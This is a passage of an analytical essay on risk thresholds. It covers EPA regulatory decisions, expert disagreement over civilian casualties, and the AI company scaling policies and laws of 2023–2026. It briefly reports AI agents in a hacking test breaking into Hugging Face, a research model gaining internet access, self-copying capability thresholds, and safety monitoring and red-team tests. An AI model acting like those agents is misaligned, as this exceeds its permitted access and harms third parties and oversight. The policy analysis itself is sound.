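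The agencies acted on every chemical with a lifetime risk above about 4 in 1,000, whatever the cost. When a hazard threatened the whole country, they always acted on risks above about 3 in 10,000. They never acted on risks below 1 in 10,000 that only a few people faced, or on risks below 1 in a million that everyone faced.

In between, the decision depended mainly on cost. Travis and colleagues had cost figures for 23 chemicals, and in the middle range agencies regulated a chemical only if doing so cost less than $2 million per life saved. That cost depended largely on whether a substitute existed and whether the factories already had the best available equipment. The importance of substitutes fits the prediction that people tolerate a strict limit when they lose little by it.

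The evidence is less tidy than this pattern suggests. Travis and colleagues drew their lines after seeing the data, and only six of the decisions they based them on dated from before 1980, so the lines mostly describe decisions made under the Reagan administration. The lower line had also moved. Before 1980, officials generally treated a risk of 1 in a million as negligible however many people were exposed. A few years later, the line for small groups was a hundred times higher.

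The count also shows how FDA treated carcinogens that enter food indirectly, which court cases would not reveal. The Delaney Clause appeared to forbid these substances, but in all 11 decisions FDA made on them between 1980 and 1985, it set a standard that did not require anyone to reduce the existing risk.

### 245 uses of pesticides

Cropper, Evans and colleagues (1992), in *The Determinants of Pesticide Regulation*, tested a similar question statistically. They studied EPA's decisions from 1975 to 1989 on 19 pesticides that cause cancer in laboratory animals. EPA decided separately for each crop, making 245 decisions in all and cancelling 96 uses. The law at the time required the agency to weigh risks against benefits.

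Their model gives the probability that EPA cancels a use:

P(cancel) = P(*a*₁*R* + *a*₂*B* + *a*₃*X* + *u* ≥ 0)

*R* is the risk, *B* is what growers would lose in the first year without the pesticide, *X* records which interest groups commented, and *u* covers all unmeasured factors. If EPA weighs risk against growers' losses, *a*₁ should be positive and *a*₂ negative. After a change of units, −*a*₁/*a*₂ is then how much of growers' income EPA was in effect willing to give up to prevent one case of cancer.

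EPA weighed cancer risks against growers' losses when deciding whether to cancel pesticides. Each extra $1 million in losses lowered the chance of cancellation by about one percentage point. The decisions implied a value of $35 million for preventing a cancer among people who spray pesticides, but only $60,000 among people who eat the food. Cropper and colleagues suggested that officials cared more about a small, identifiable group facing a large risk. Officials may also have distrusted the estimates for consumers, which assumed that every food carried the maximum legal residue.

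The $35 million estimate is uncertain. Its standard error is almost $20 million, and it depends on the assumption that 10,000 people spray each crop, although Cropper and colleagues say elsewhere in the same paper that the number ranges from a few dozen to a few thousand. With 2,000 sprayers, the same coefficients give about $178 million.

The study does help show whether regulators respond to a product's value or to its sellers' lobbying, which the food and air pollution cases left open. Comments from growers made cancellation less likely, while comments from environmental groups made it more likely and had about twice the effect. Growers' losses still affected decisions after the model accounted for these comments, so value seems to matter in its own right. The study could not measure manufacturers' influence because they commented on nearly every decision, leaving too few decisions without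 their comments for comparison.

Cropper and colleagues also tested the pattern that Travis and colleagues had described. They found no risk so low that EPA always ignored it. EPA cancelled the fungicide captan on 44 fruits and vegetables, many of them with tiny estimated risks, because growers would lose almost nothing. Adding an upper threshold, above which EPA always cancels, did not significantly improve the model either. Captan strongly affects this result because it accounts for 44 of the 96 cancellations, and EPA decided all 44 in the same review.

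Congress later replaced that balancing test with a health standard. *An analysis of regulatory decisions on food-use pesticides*, a University of Maryland study, examined 2,722 uses of older pesticides under the new law and found that risks to consumers influenced what EPA did to reduce exposure.

### One agency under different laws

Van Houtven and Cropper (1996), in *When is a Life Too Costly to Save?*, compared these pesticide decisions with decisions on 39 asbestos products and 40 sources of toxic air pollution. EPA regulated the asbestos products under another law that required balancing, while the pollution sources were then under a health-only standard.

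| Decisions | What the law said about cost | Implied value of preventing one cancer, in 1989 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Pesticides (people who spray them) | Weigh it | $52 million |
| Asbestos products | Weigh it | $49 million |
| Toxic air pollutants, before the 1987 ruling | Ignore it | $15 million |
| Toxic air pollutants, after the ruling | Ignore it until the risk is acceptable | More than $200 million |

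Before 1987, EPA weighed costs under a law that prohibited it from doing so, and it was less willing to spend money to prevent a case of cancer than under the laws that called for balancing. After the vinyl chloride ruling that year, Van Houtven and Cropper found no clear sign that cost affected decisions where the most exposed person faced a risk above 1 in 10,000. Below that level, the implied value of preventing a case was still about $15 million. They tested whether the change had begun before the ruling or only some time after it, and rejected both possibilities.

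EPA considered several kinds of source both before and after the ruling. It declined to regulate coal-fired boilers both times, but reversed its decision on phosphorus plants. In 1984 it estimated that a plant's radioactive emissions gave its most exposed neighbour a 1 in 1,000 chance of cancer. The agency wrote that, considering only that person, "this relatively high risk might well have led to a decision to regulate". It declined because it expected only about one case every 17 years and because of factors such as cost. The most cost-effective control available works out at about $83 million per case prevented. In 1989 EPA put the risk lower, at about 6 in 10,000, but ordered a cut to 1 in 10,000 at roughly $50 million per case. If EPA had applied a limit of $15 million per case, it would have rejected controls on phosphorus plants in both years.

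Even after the ruling, EPA did not always act on risks above the threshold. In 1989 it took no action on four other radioactive sources with risks between 1.5 and 3 in 10,000.

The air pollution results are fairly good evidence that thresholds fail when they leave out benefits. For years, officials applied a health-only standard less strictly than it was written. Congress replaced the standard three years after a court made officials apply it, though not only because of cost.

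The asbestos results point the other way, because a balancing test exposes every item in the calculation to challenge in a way that a plain number does not. EPA had weighed the cost of banning each product, as the law required, and it banned 27 of the 39. A federal appeals court overturned the ban because it thought the costs were too high for the benefits. It also faulted EPA for ignoring the dangers of substitutes and the decades that would pass before most of the cancers appeared. The overturned ban covered replacement linings for drum brakes, where EPA had expected to prevent 136 cancers at about $100,000 each.

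### Forbidden, weighed and ignored

In Travis and colleagues' data, regulators always acted on the largest risks, ignored the smallest and weighed cost against benefit in between. HSE's guidelines in Britain set out the same three bands. A yearly risk of death above about 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, is unacceptable unless there are exceptional reasons to allow it. A risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between those levels, the employer must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

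The British and American figures are roughly similar. Over a 70-year life, the British figure of 1 in 10,000 a year adds up to about 7 in 1,000, and American agencies always acted on risks above 4 in 1,000. The British figure of 1 in a million a year adds up to 7 in 100,000, and American agencies never acted on risks below 10 in 100,000 when few people were exposed. The comparison is only rough because HSE counts deaths, while the American agencies counted cancers and used deliberately high estimates.

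The top band looks like a counterexample to the claim about thresholds, because it limits harm without considering benefits. American agencies seem to have kept to such a limit even where no statute specified a number.

But "regulated" in these studies often means that an agency ordered some reduction in the risk, so crossing the American line did not usually lead to a ban. Plants that turn coal into coke exposed their nearest neighbours to a cancer risk of 7 in 1,000. In 1989 EPA had them fit controls that cut the risk to 2 in 10,000, at about $10 million per case, and coke production continued. In the terms used here, the American upper line was mostly a trigger threshold, not a prohibitive one.

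It is also uncertain whether the line exists for pesticides, some of which EPA did ban. In Van Houtven and Cropper's version of the test, a model with upper lines needed a score of 7.82 to beat plain balancing at the usual 5% level, and it scored 7.80. That is too close to conclude that there was no line. But the method placed each line at the lowest risk above which EPA had cancelled everything, which probably overstates how well the model fits. For people who spray pesticides, the line was at about 1 in 100, a risk so high that few useful products would exceed it.

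I do not think the three-band pattern refutes the claim, but it does rule out the strongest version. Regulators can accept a limit that ignores benefits if it is set high enough and a balancing test covers everything below it. Kotowski and colleagues' theoretical model pointed to much the same combination.

### Judging how many civilians may die

These studies describe what agencies did as institutions, but the usual defence of balancing rests on individual judgement. The argument is that an experienced person who knows the facts of a case will reach a better answer by weighing them than by applying a number fixed in advance. Lawyers make this argument most often about the proportionality rule for attacks that may kill civilians.

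*Unreliable Protection* (De Wijze, Statman and colleagues, 2020) tested how reliably people apply that rule. According to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, the participants were 289 academics from 11 countries who specialise in the law or ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 members of the American public. They read two wartime scenarios and judged how much harm to civilians would be legitimate in each.

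De Wijze and colleagues tested whether answers changed with the relevant facts, whether they resisted bias, and whether experts agreed. The academics and officers did well on the relevant facts and understood the principle in the abstract, which the public did not. But neither expert group came reasonably close to agreeing on an answer. In both groups, Americans differed sharply from non-Americans, and Israeli officers accepted fewer civilian deaths than American officers.

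Experts can respond sensibly to the facts and still disagree about whether an attack is lawful. Suppose that one officer would accept 2 civilian deaths to destroy a supply depot and 6 to destroy a headquarters, while another would accept 20 and 60. Both take the target's value into account, and both think the headquarters is worth three times as much as the depot. But if an attack on the headquarters were expected to kill 30 civilians, the first officer would consider it a crime and the second would consider it lawful.

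Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan, one of the researchers, described a missing coefficient that would convert military value into permitted deaths. He told the Israel Democracy Institute that "nobody can actually say what this number should be."

This disagreement weakens the case for balancing, because the protection civilians get depends partly on who is deciding. It gives less support to a fixed limit, since somebody would have to choose the number, and the obvious people to ask are the same experts who disagree. A limit such as the American military's old casualty cut-off value would make commanders more consistent, but their decisions could still be wrong. Disagreement may also be smaller in practice, because the participants were judging short written scenarios, while real commanders have lawyers, colleagues and standing orders to guide them.

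Related studies suggest that values cause much of the disagreement. *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine*, by Sulitzeanu-Kenan, Kremnitzer and Alon, describes an experiment on targeted killings with 331 lawyers and legal academics. The experts' judgements of proportionality followed the relevant facts but also correlated with their own policy preferences. *Political ideology shapes views on acceptable civilian casualties in war* (Petrova, 2026) reports six studies in Israel and the United States that asked people for the largest number of unintended civilian deaths they could accept in a war of self-defence. People on the right gave higher numbers than people on the left, even when both countries in the scenario were fictional. If the gap comes from values, better intelligence about a target will not close it.

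*In Bello Proportionality*, by three of the researchers who ran the 2020 experiment, concludes that the disagreement casts serious doubt on experts' ability to give practical guidance. It proposes thinking about proportionality through virtue ethics, which focuses on the character of the person acting. Amichai Cohen of the Israel Democracy Institute concluded, more practically, that the law should focus on the steps an army takes before an attack and on how it investigates afterwards. None of this work is an independent replication, because Statman or Sulitzeanu-Kenan also took part in each of the other two experiments.

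### Orderly agencies and disorderly experts

Counts of past decisions suggest that regulators' choices are consistent. Van Houtven and Cropper's basic pesticide model correctly predicts 86% of EPA's choices, compared with 61% for guessing "not cancelled" every time. Experts' judgements about war appear less consistent.

Part of the difference is that one agency, EPA, made the pesticide decisions. It had written procedures, published its reasoning and invited objections. Its guidance suggested that regulation was worthwhile up to about $1.5 million per life saved. The experts on war answered as individuals, with no agreed figure to start from.

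In both kinds of evidence, officials and officers responded to the right facts, but the amount of benefit they required to justify a given harm varied widely. EPA's decisions were orderly within each programme, but the value they implied for preventing a case of cancer was nearly 600 times higher for people who spray pesticides than for people who eat the treated food.

A legislature that dislikes this inconsistency could set the exchange rate between harms and benefits rather than a fixed harm threshold, for example by telling every agency to spend up to a stated sum to prevent a death. Officials would still count the benefits in each case, but they could no longer decide privately how much a life was worth. This is feasible for pesticides, where harms and benefits can at least be estimated. It is much harder in war, where nobody has a unit for measuring military advantage, and it may be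 just as hard for a new technology whose harms have not happened yet.

### What AI experts say they want

There are too few past decisions about AI to count, so researchers have asked experts what they would prefer. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, invited 379 people to take part in September and October 2024, and 166 did. Most of those invited belonged to a network of AI policy experts run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and the rest were AI researchers. Respondents rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

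| Type of threshold | Average support for having it | A response to crossing it, with average support |
|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | 1.13 | Add safeguards (1.23) |
| Risk threshold, based on the probability and severity of harm | 1.07 | Examine the system further before release (1.49) |
| Red line | 1.01 | Pause development and release (1.27) |
| Training compute threshold | 0.28 | Carry out extra risk assessments (0.97) |

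Participants also liked the three-band scheme. They wanted a level above which risk is unacceptable (1.25) and a level below which it is broadly acceptable (0.91). They thought that when a risk fell between the two levels, companies should add safeguards unless the cost was grossly disproportionate to the benefit (0.90).

Their support was weaker for statements that came close to a strict rule. Their responses averaged exactly zero on whether risk estimates are too unreliable for a rule such as "if a system exceeds the threshold, it may not be deployed". They agreed only mildly that thresholds should be numerical (0.62), and nearly a third took no side. They also agreed mildly that risk thresholds should rest on something like a cost-benefit analysis (0.59), which would mean weighing benefits when setting the threshold.

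Schuett and colleagues defined a red line as a capability that is unacceptable whatever safeguards a company adds. They didn't ask participants whether a red line should still hold if the forbidden system would also cure a disease or earn a fortune, so the support for red lines doesn't show how many would accept a limit that ignores benefits. They also didn't ask where any line should go. The experts on war agreed on the principle too, and disagreed only when someone asked them for a number.

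Schuett and colleagues acknowledged other weaknesses. They did not ask whether thresholds are a good tool, which may have implied that thresholds are desirable. Participants may also have understood the terms differently.

EPA's choices cost growers and factories money, whereas survey respondents lose nothing by agreeing with a statement. One survey result gives a hint of how much this difference matters. People outside the private sector agreed that training compute should be used to pick out systems for closer scrutiny (0.79), while people who worked in the private sector, some of whom worked for companies that would face the scrutiny, leaned slightly against it (−0.17).

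## AI company practice: capability thresholds from 2023 to 2026

Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first company policy with capability thresholds in September 2023, and that eleven other companies had followed by early 2026. A company that adopts a threshold may have to delay a product, but because the policies are voluntary, the company can also rewrite the threshold.

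### The if-then design

A company names a dangerous ability, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, and lists the safeguards that a model with that ability would need. It then tests its models at intervals. If a model has the ability, the company must put the safeguards in place before it continues. If it can't, it must stop, so the threshold acts as a prohibition only when the company can't provide the safeguards.

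Ability is a proxy for harm, and in one respect it is a worse proxy than decibels are in factory noise limits. Customers pay for a model's abilities, while nobody wants noise for its own sake, and a model with enough knowledge of viruses to help a terrorist could also help someone developing a vaccine. Companies also try to measure what a model could do without safeguards, because a thief could cheaply retrain a stolen model to stop refusing dangerous requests. A model that always refuses such requests can therefore still exceed the threshold.

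Most of the thresholds are defined in words rather than numbers. For example, a current threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers models that can "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe. Two honest testers could easily disagree about what "significantly" means. *Responsible Scaling*, from the think tank IAPS, suggested yearly probabilities instead. Under its proposal, a company that set its fourth danger level at a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year would set its third at 1 in a million. But nobody has a good way to measure the yearly probability of a disaster that has never happened, so these figures would appear more precise than the evidence justifies.

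### Anthropic's original pause

Anthropic (2023) loosely modelled its "AI safety levels" on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. It placed its models at level 2. Level 3 covered models that substantially raised the risk of a catastrophe through misuse, or showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and keep running without human help. A catastrophe meant something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

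This version contained more numbers than its successors. A model would count as showing early signs of self-copying if it succeeded at 50% of a set of tasks. Anthropic would test again whenever *effective compute*, which counts better training methods as well as more computing power, had grown fourfold. It also aimed to set the warning level at about a sixth of the effective compute at which the real danger would begin. If a model fell just below the warning level, the next test would come at about four times that level, before the danger began at about six times.

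If a test went off before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would follow these steps:

1. Pause training and check whether the test had been too sensitive.
2. If it had been, write a better test and update the policy before continuing.
3. If the model really was close to the next level, keep training paused until the safeguards were in place.
4. If the model had already passed that level, lock away its *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, and consider deleting them.

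Anthropic wrote that the scheme "implies that we commit to pause the scaling" whenever its safety measures fell behind, and it promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

Under Anthropic's rules, a model's benefits could not excuse missing safeguards. The company would loosen the rules only in an extreme emergency, for example if a rogue state were about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help stop it. It expressly refused to treat other companies' dangerous models as an excuse for its own, because that could start a "race to the bottom".

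### The first revisions

Anthropic began removing numerical requirements from its policy in October 2024. Anthropic (2026) admits in its policy changelog that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had not designed its tests in one area to establish the sixfold safety margin. Its methods were not good enough to predict such a margin with confidence. The new version dropped the margin and allowed six months between tests instead of three. Anthropic also stopped specifying its tests in advance and required itself to argue that a model was far enough from the threshold.

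The October 2024 version also gave more weight to rivals' conduct. Under the clause as worded in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic might lower its own safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic's models would then add little to the risk. It would have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. Adding a marginal-risk clause to an existing threshold counts as softening it, so Anthropic had softened its thresholds sixteen months before the rewrite that drew most of the criticism.

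However, if Anthropic could not show that a model was safely below a threshold, the policy required it to act as though the model had passed it. This happened in May 2025, when the company activated its level 3 safeguards, including filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. Holden Karnofsky, who later led the policy's rewrite, explains in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

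In the same month, Anthropic stopped requiring its level 3 security to prevent theft by sophisticated insiders, meaning employees with access to the systems that handle a model's weights. It reasoned that the danger came mainly from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and that a few dishonest employees would hardly affect this. If so, Anthropic had changed only its estimate of the harm and had kept its threshold. But it relaxed the standard just as it was about to apply it, which invites the suspicion that it did so to make the standard easier to meet.

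### The rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic (2026) described the cost of the level 3 safeguards as reasonable. The next levels looked far more expensive because they seemed to require protecting model weights from states. RAND, a research organisation, had judged the strictest grade of such security "currently not possible". According to Karnofsky, Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability that its models would reach the higher thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to be ready by then without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so tightly that the effect would be similar.

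On 24 February 2026, Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which no longer implied that the company would pause. The policy lists the safeguards Anthropic plans to maintain whatever anyone else does, including those activated in 2025. A separate list contains stricter safeguards that Anthropic recommends for the whole industry but will not promise to adopt alone. Protection against theft by states is now on this second list.

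Anthropic must also publish a report every three to six months on the risks of its models and explain whether it believes those risks are "justified by corresponding benefits". The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer carry out this balancing test. If they rely heavily on the argument that rivals' models are dangerous anyway, they need approval from the board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that oversees the policy.

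Anthropic still promises to delay its work in two situations, both involving a model that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no rival is close to one, it will wait until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If all rivals with such a model have strong safety measures, Anthropic will wait until its own are at least as good.

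The later versions changed less. In April, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, revised the threshold for automated research for the second time in about three months. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because of automation. In Anthropic's example, if effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, it would grow about 81-fold in a year at double speed.

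The July revision covers a harder case, in which AI tools only offset a slowdown. If progress would have slowed to threefold growth a year without the tools, and they bring it back up to ninefold, they have doubled its speed, because ninefold growth is two successive threefold increases. Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed, because the overall pace is no faster than before. It wants to detect runaway self-improvement, and a steady pace may continue without accelerating. Still, AI could be responsible for half of all progress without triggering this part of the test.

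### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic found its tests much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were also ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automated research, but acknowledged that the judgement was more subjective than it would have liked.

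The 2025 policy already specified what Anthropic should do when it was unsure, so ambiguity alone is not a reason to give up the pause. But ambiguity made that rule burdensome, because at the higher levels the company might have had to stop work over a danger it couldn't demonstrate to anyone else.

The main reason Anthropic gives in the policy itself is competition from rivals. It argues that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this "has not yet arisen", so it changed the policy based on a forecast. In the policy, Anthropic describes the problem as one of collective action, but Karnofsky is more pessimistic. He thinks some companies not far behind the leaders would see a rival's pause as an opportunity. If he is right, mutual promises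 would not be enough to restore the pause, and governments would have to impose it.

Karnofsky also said the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could have forced the company into a very damaging pause with little benefit to the public. He felt an "enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the models lacked the relevant abilities, although he did not think the company had made any unreasonable calls. His account is valuable because he was there, but he had been pushing for the change for about a year and had reason to dwell on the old policy's faults.

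Even if he is entirely right about the pressure, Anthropic could have kept the pause and let an outside body decide whether a model had crossed the threshold. The current policy does require outside review of a risk report, but only if the report covers a model that has reached the automated-research threshold and the public version omits important information, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for a review.

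### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, charged that Anthropic, by rewriting the policy, broke promises that many people had relied on in making important decisions. Karnofsky answered that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had said it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. He conceded that many people thought the company had bound itself to pause, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

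The critics have the stronger argument. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, written for the British government, Anthropic called the commitment to pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of its policy. The 2025 version of the policy opened by describing a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, and the clause about rivals was in a footnote. The footnote disclosed that the commitment was conditional, but Anthropic had not advertised it that way.

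Williams and Freund, who published their assessment with the research organisation GovAI, disliked the rewrite at first but came to view it more favourably. They thought Anthropic could have paused and fallen behind, kept the pledge and later used the exception for rivals, or dropped the pledge and explained why. They preferred the last option because relying on the exception would have tempted the company to understate how much risk its models added. They also valued the risk reports, which cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally.

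They had several reservations. Other companies might weaken their own policies and cite Anthropic as an excuse. Anthropic would still largely be "grading its own homework", and it could have made more promises that did not depend on other companies, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals. It also used to start with strong future safeguards that it could lower if rivals were careless, but now starts with weaker ones that it will raise if rivals are careful or it has a clear lead. As a result, when nobody knows what rivals are doing, the policy now leans towards continuing development, where it used to lean towards safety.

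### Total and marginal risk

Suppose one powerful model creates a 10 in 1,000 risk of catastrophe each year. A second company releases a similar model, which raises the total to only 11 in 1,000 because most of the people who would misuse it could have misused the first one. Each company can truthfully say that withdrawing its own model would lower the risk by just 1 in 1,000, so neither is accountable for most of the risk they have created together.

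Companies can avoid this by comparing a model with the world at a fixed date. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic compared what an attacker could do using the model with what the same attacker could do using the online resources of 2023. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework uses the tools available in 2021 as the baseline for some thresholds. Under its current policy, Anthropic must still estimate the total risk remaining after safeguards and acknowledge it when it is significant, but may then cite its small marginal contribution as a reason to go ahead.

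The other large developers also take rivals' conduct into account. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another company releases a highly capable model without comparable ones. It must announce the change publicly, judge that it does not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm, and stay more protective than the other company. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework recommends safeguards for the whole industry, and the company says its own adoption of them may depend on whether others adopt them too. In Meta's framework of the same month, a model reaches the top level only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so the existence of other dangerous tools can keep it below that level.

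The companies differ more in how they treat benefits. Meta says it considers them alongside risks when deciding how to develop and release a model. Google DeepMind wrote in 2024 that strict safeguards can slow innovation and that it wanted to strike a balance. OpenAI's thresholds concern severe harm, and the company asks whether its safeguards reduce that harm enough, but it does not formally weigh benefits against the remaining harm. Anthropic now has the most explicit balancing test of the four, although in 2023 its policy came closest to a fixed limit.

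### OpenAI stops twice

In February 2026, Karnofsky wrote that he did not believe any leading AI company would, on its own, pause or significantly slow its work because of a policy of this kind. OpenAI paused some of its training that summer.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model not involved in the break-in, had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. A model reaches that level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a goal. OpenAI paused any work with Astra that did not yet meet its new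 security requirements.

Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that this was the first time OpenAI had paused any development for safety reasons, and that its framework had committed it to pausing at the Critical level. OpenAI also estimated that the monitoring needed under the stricter rules takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the model activity being monitored.

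The large run restarted on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold but could still be released because the safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. The framework's highest threshold therefore worked as a trigger for safeguards rather than a red line. In tests where people tried to trick the model into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI relies on filters and monitoring to catch what the model lets through.

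It is hard to tell how much the threshold contributed to the August pause. OpenAI said it slowed down because of both the break-in and the evidence about Astra. It told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the break-in, but in September it described the two weeks as a pause after the break-in to strengthen its training systems.

The next pause had a clearer cause. From 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet, as the company explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). It did not need a capability test to decide to stop. Accidents may be better than thresholds at halting work, because it is much harder to dispute whether a break-in happened than whether a model gives "significant" help, but a company that relies on accidents has to wait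 for one before it stops.

Anthropic did not follow, arguing that its safeguards prevent the kind of misbehaviour that might call for such a pause (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). It cited a 186-page risk report to support this (The Next Web, *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*). In June, however, Anthropic had called for a global pause in AI development (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). Both positions fit its new policy, under which it would stop alongside its rivals but does not promise to stop alone.

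### From thresholds to safety cases

In August, OpenAI said it would revise its framework, and in November it introduced safety cases. It now also reviews a model before moving it from research to staff use, and again before release. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as an organised, defensible argument that a system is "acceptably safe" for a particular use. *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* notes that aviation and nuclear power already use them.

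A safety case can shift the burden of proof to the developer. Under a simple capability threshold, a model may proceed unless a test shows that it is dangerous, whereas under a safety case the developer must show that it is safe enough. If the evidence is as unclear as Anthropic found it in biology, the model may proceed under the first rule but not the second. Anthropic had already taken much the same approach in 2024 by requiring itself to show that a model was below the threshold.

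But "acceptably safe" is no more precise than "significantly help". A company that judges its own safety case can decide that a risk is acceptable because the product is valuable or because a rival's is worse. Karnofsky prefers risk reports because the writer of a safety case sets out to show that the company has met a standard, while the writer of a risk report only has to describe the risk. Anthropic recommends that third parties across the industry decide whether developers' safety arguments are adequate, which would matter more than the choice between safety cases and risk reports.

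### What loosened the thresholds

Published policies are better evidence of what companies promised than of what they did. The public knows about Anthropic's late tests in 2024 because Anthropic disclosed them. The yearly outside review that Anthropic promises covers whether it followed its procedures, but not whether its decisions were sound. OpenAI revealed only after the break-in that its monitoring had not covered every training run in which models used tools. Outsiders also cannot see a threshold that a company crossed without declaring it, or a delay that it never announced.

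On the available evidence, competition did the most to loosen the thresholds. The best sign of this is the two situations in which Anthropic still promises to delay. In one, it is far ahead of every other company. Stopping then would deprive the public of at least as much as a pause would today, since no other company could supply a similar model, and the tests would be just as ambiguous. The main difference is that stopping would not give the lead to a less careful rival. If lost benefits or poor measurement had mainly caused the loosening, Anthropic would have had little reason to keep promising a delay in that situation.

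Measurement problems were the second most important factor. They account for most of the changes in 2024, when Anthropic gave up its safety margin and its fixed tests, and they later made it hard to explain the case for a pause to anyone outside the company. Concern for the benefits that the public would lose seems to have mattered least, even though the current policy mentions benefits more than the original did.

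A company may also cite competition because it is easier to say in public that rivals force it to continue than that it wants the revenue. Karnofsky was fairly open about the burden on business. He wanted the most risk reduction "per unit of business pain", because he thought that demanding too much would provoke a backlash against safety work in general. Anthropic kept the safeguards it could sustain and gave up the promise that might have stopped its business, as one would expect if thresholds last when they burden companies little.

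OpenAI's pauses show that a leading developer can stop some of its most important work for about two weeks while competitors carry on, but the pause Anthropic gave up might have lasted years.

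## AI laws and proposals that contain numbers

A law can bind a company's rivals as well as the company, which would remove Anthropic's main reason for giving up its pause. The AI laws of Europe, California and New York contain numerical thresholds. Most determine which developers have extra duties, and the others set how large a harm must be to count as catastrophic. Crossing a threshold does not oblige a developer to withhold a model.

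### Lines drawn in computing power

The European Union's AI Act (2024) and California's SB 53 (2025) both sort models by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them, with thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 operations respectively. A common rule of thumb for estimating this number is to multiply the number of weights in the model by the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training text, and then by six. By this estimate, training a model with 400 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes about 3.6 × 10^25 operations, which is above the European threshold but well below California's.

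The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of serious harm across the European market. Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and guard against theft. The developer can ask for an exemption by arguing that the model does not pose such risks despite exceeding the threshold, but not by arguing that it is useful. The Commission can order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model only if it has evidence of a serious risk, not just because the model exceeds the threshold.

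SB 53, whose text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), puts its heavier duties on developers that use more than 10^26 operations to train a model and have yearly revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and report serious incidents within 15 days. The law itself does not stop them from releasing the model, whatever the assessment found.

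Training compute is a proxy for ability, which is a proxy for harm, and a fixed compute threshold goes out of date as training methods improve. If better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability to a third every year, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 in about two years, and a developer could then reach it without coming under the Californian law.

Lawmakers expected these thresholds to need revision. The European Commission can change the EU's compute threshold without a new law, and it can also designate a model below it as a systemic risk. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the state's definitions, although only the legislature can change them. The department must favour definitions that developers can apply before training and that outsiders can verify. Compute thresholds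 meet both criteria well, but capability tests do badly on the first because developers learn what a model can do only by training it.

President Biden set an earlier American threshold in October 2023, when he ordered developers to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the whole order in January 2025, and in another order that week he described such policies as barriers to innovation. The threshold only triggered reporting, so it prevented few benefits, but the new government still removed it because it opposed the wider policy.

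### Fifty people or a billion dollars

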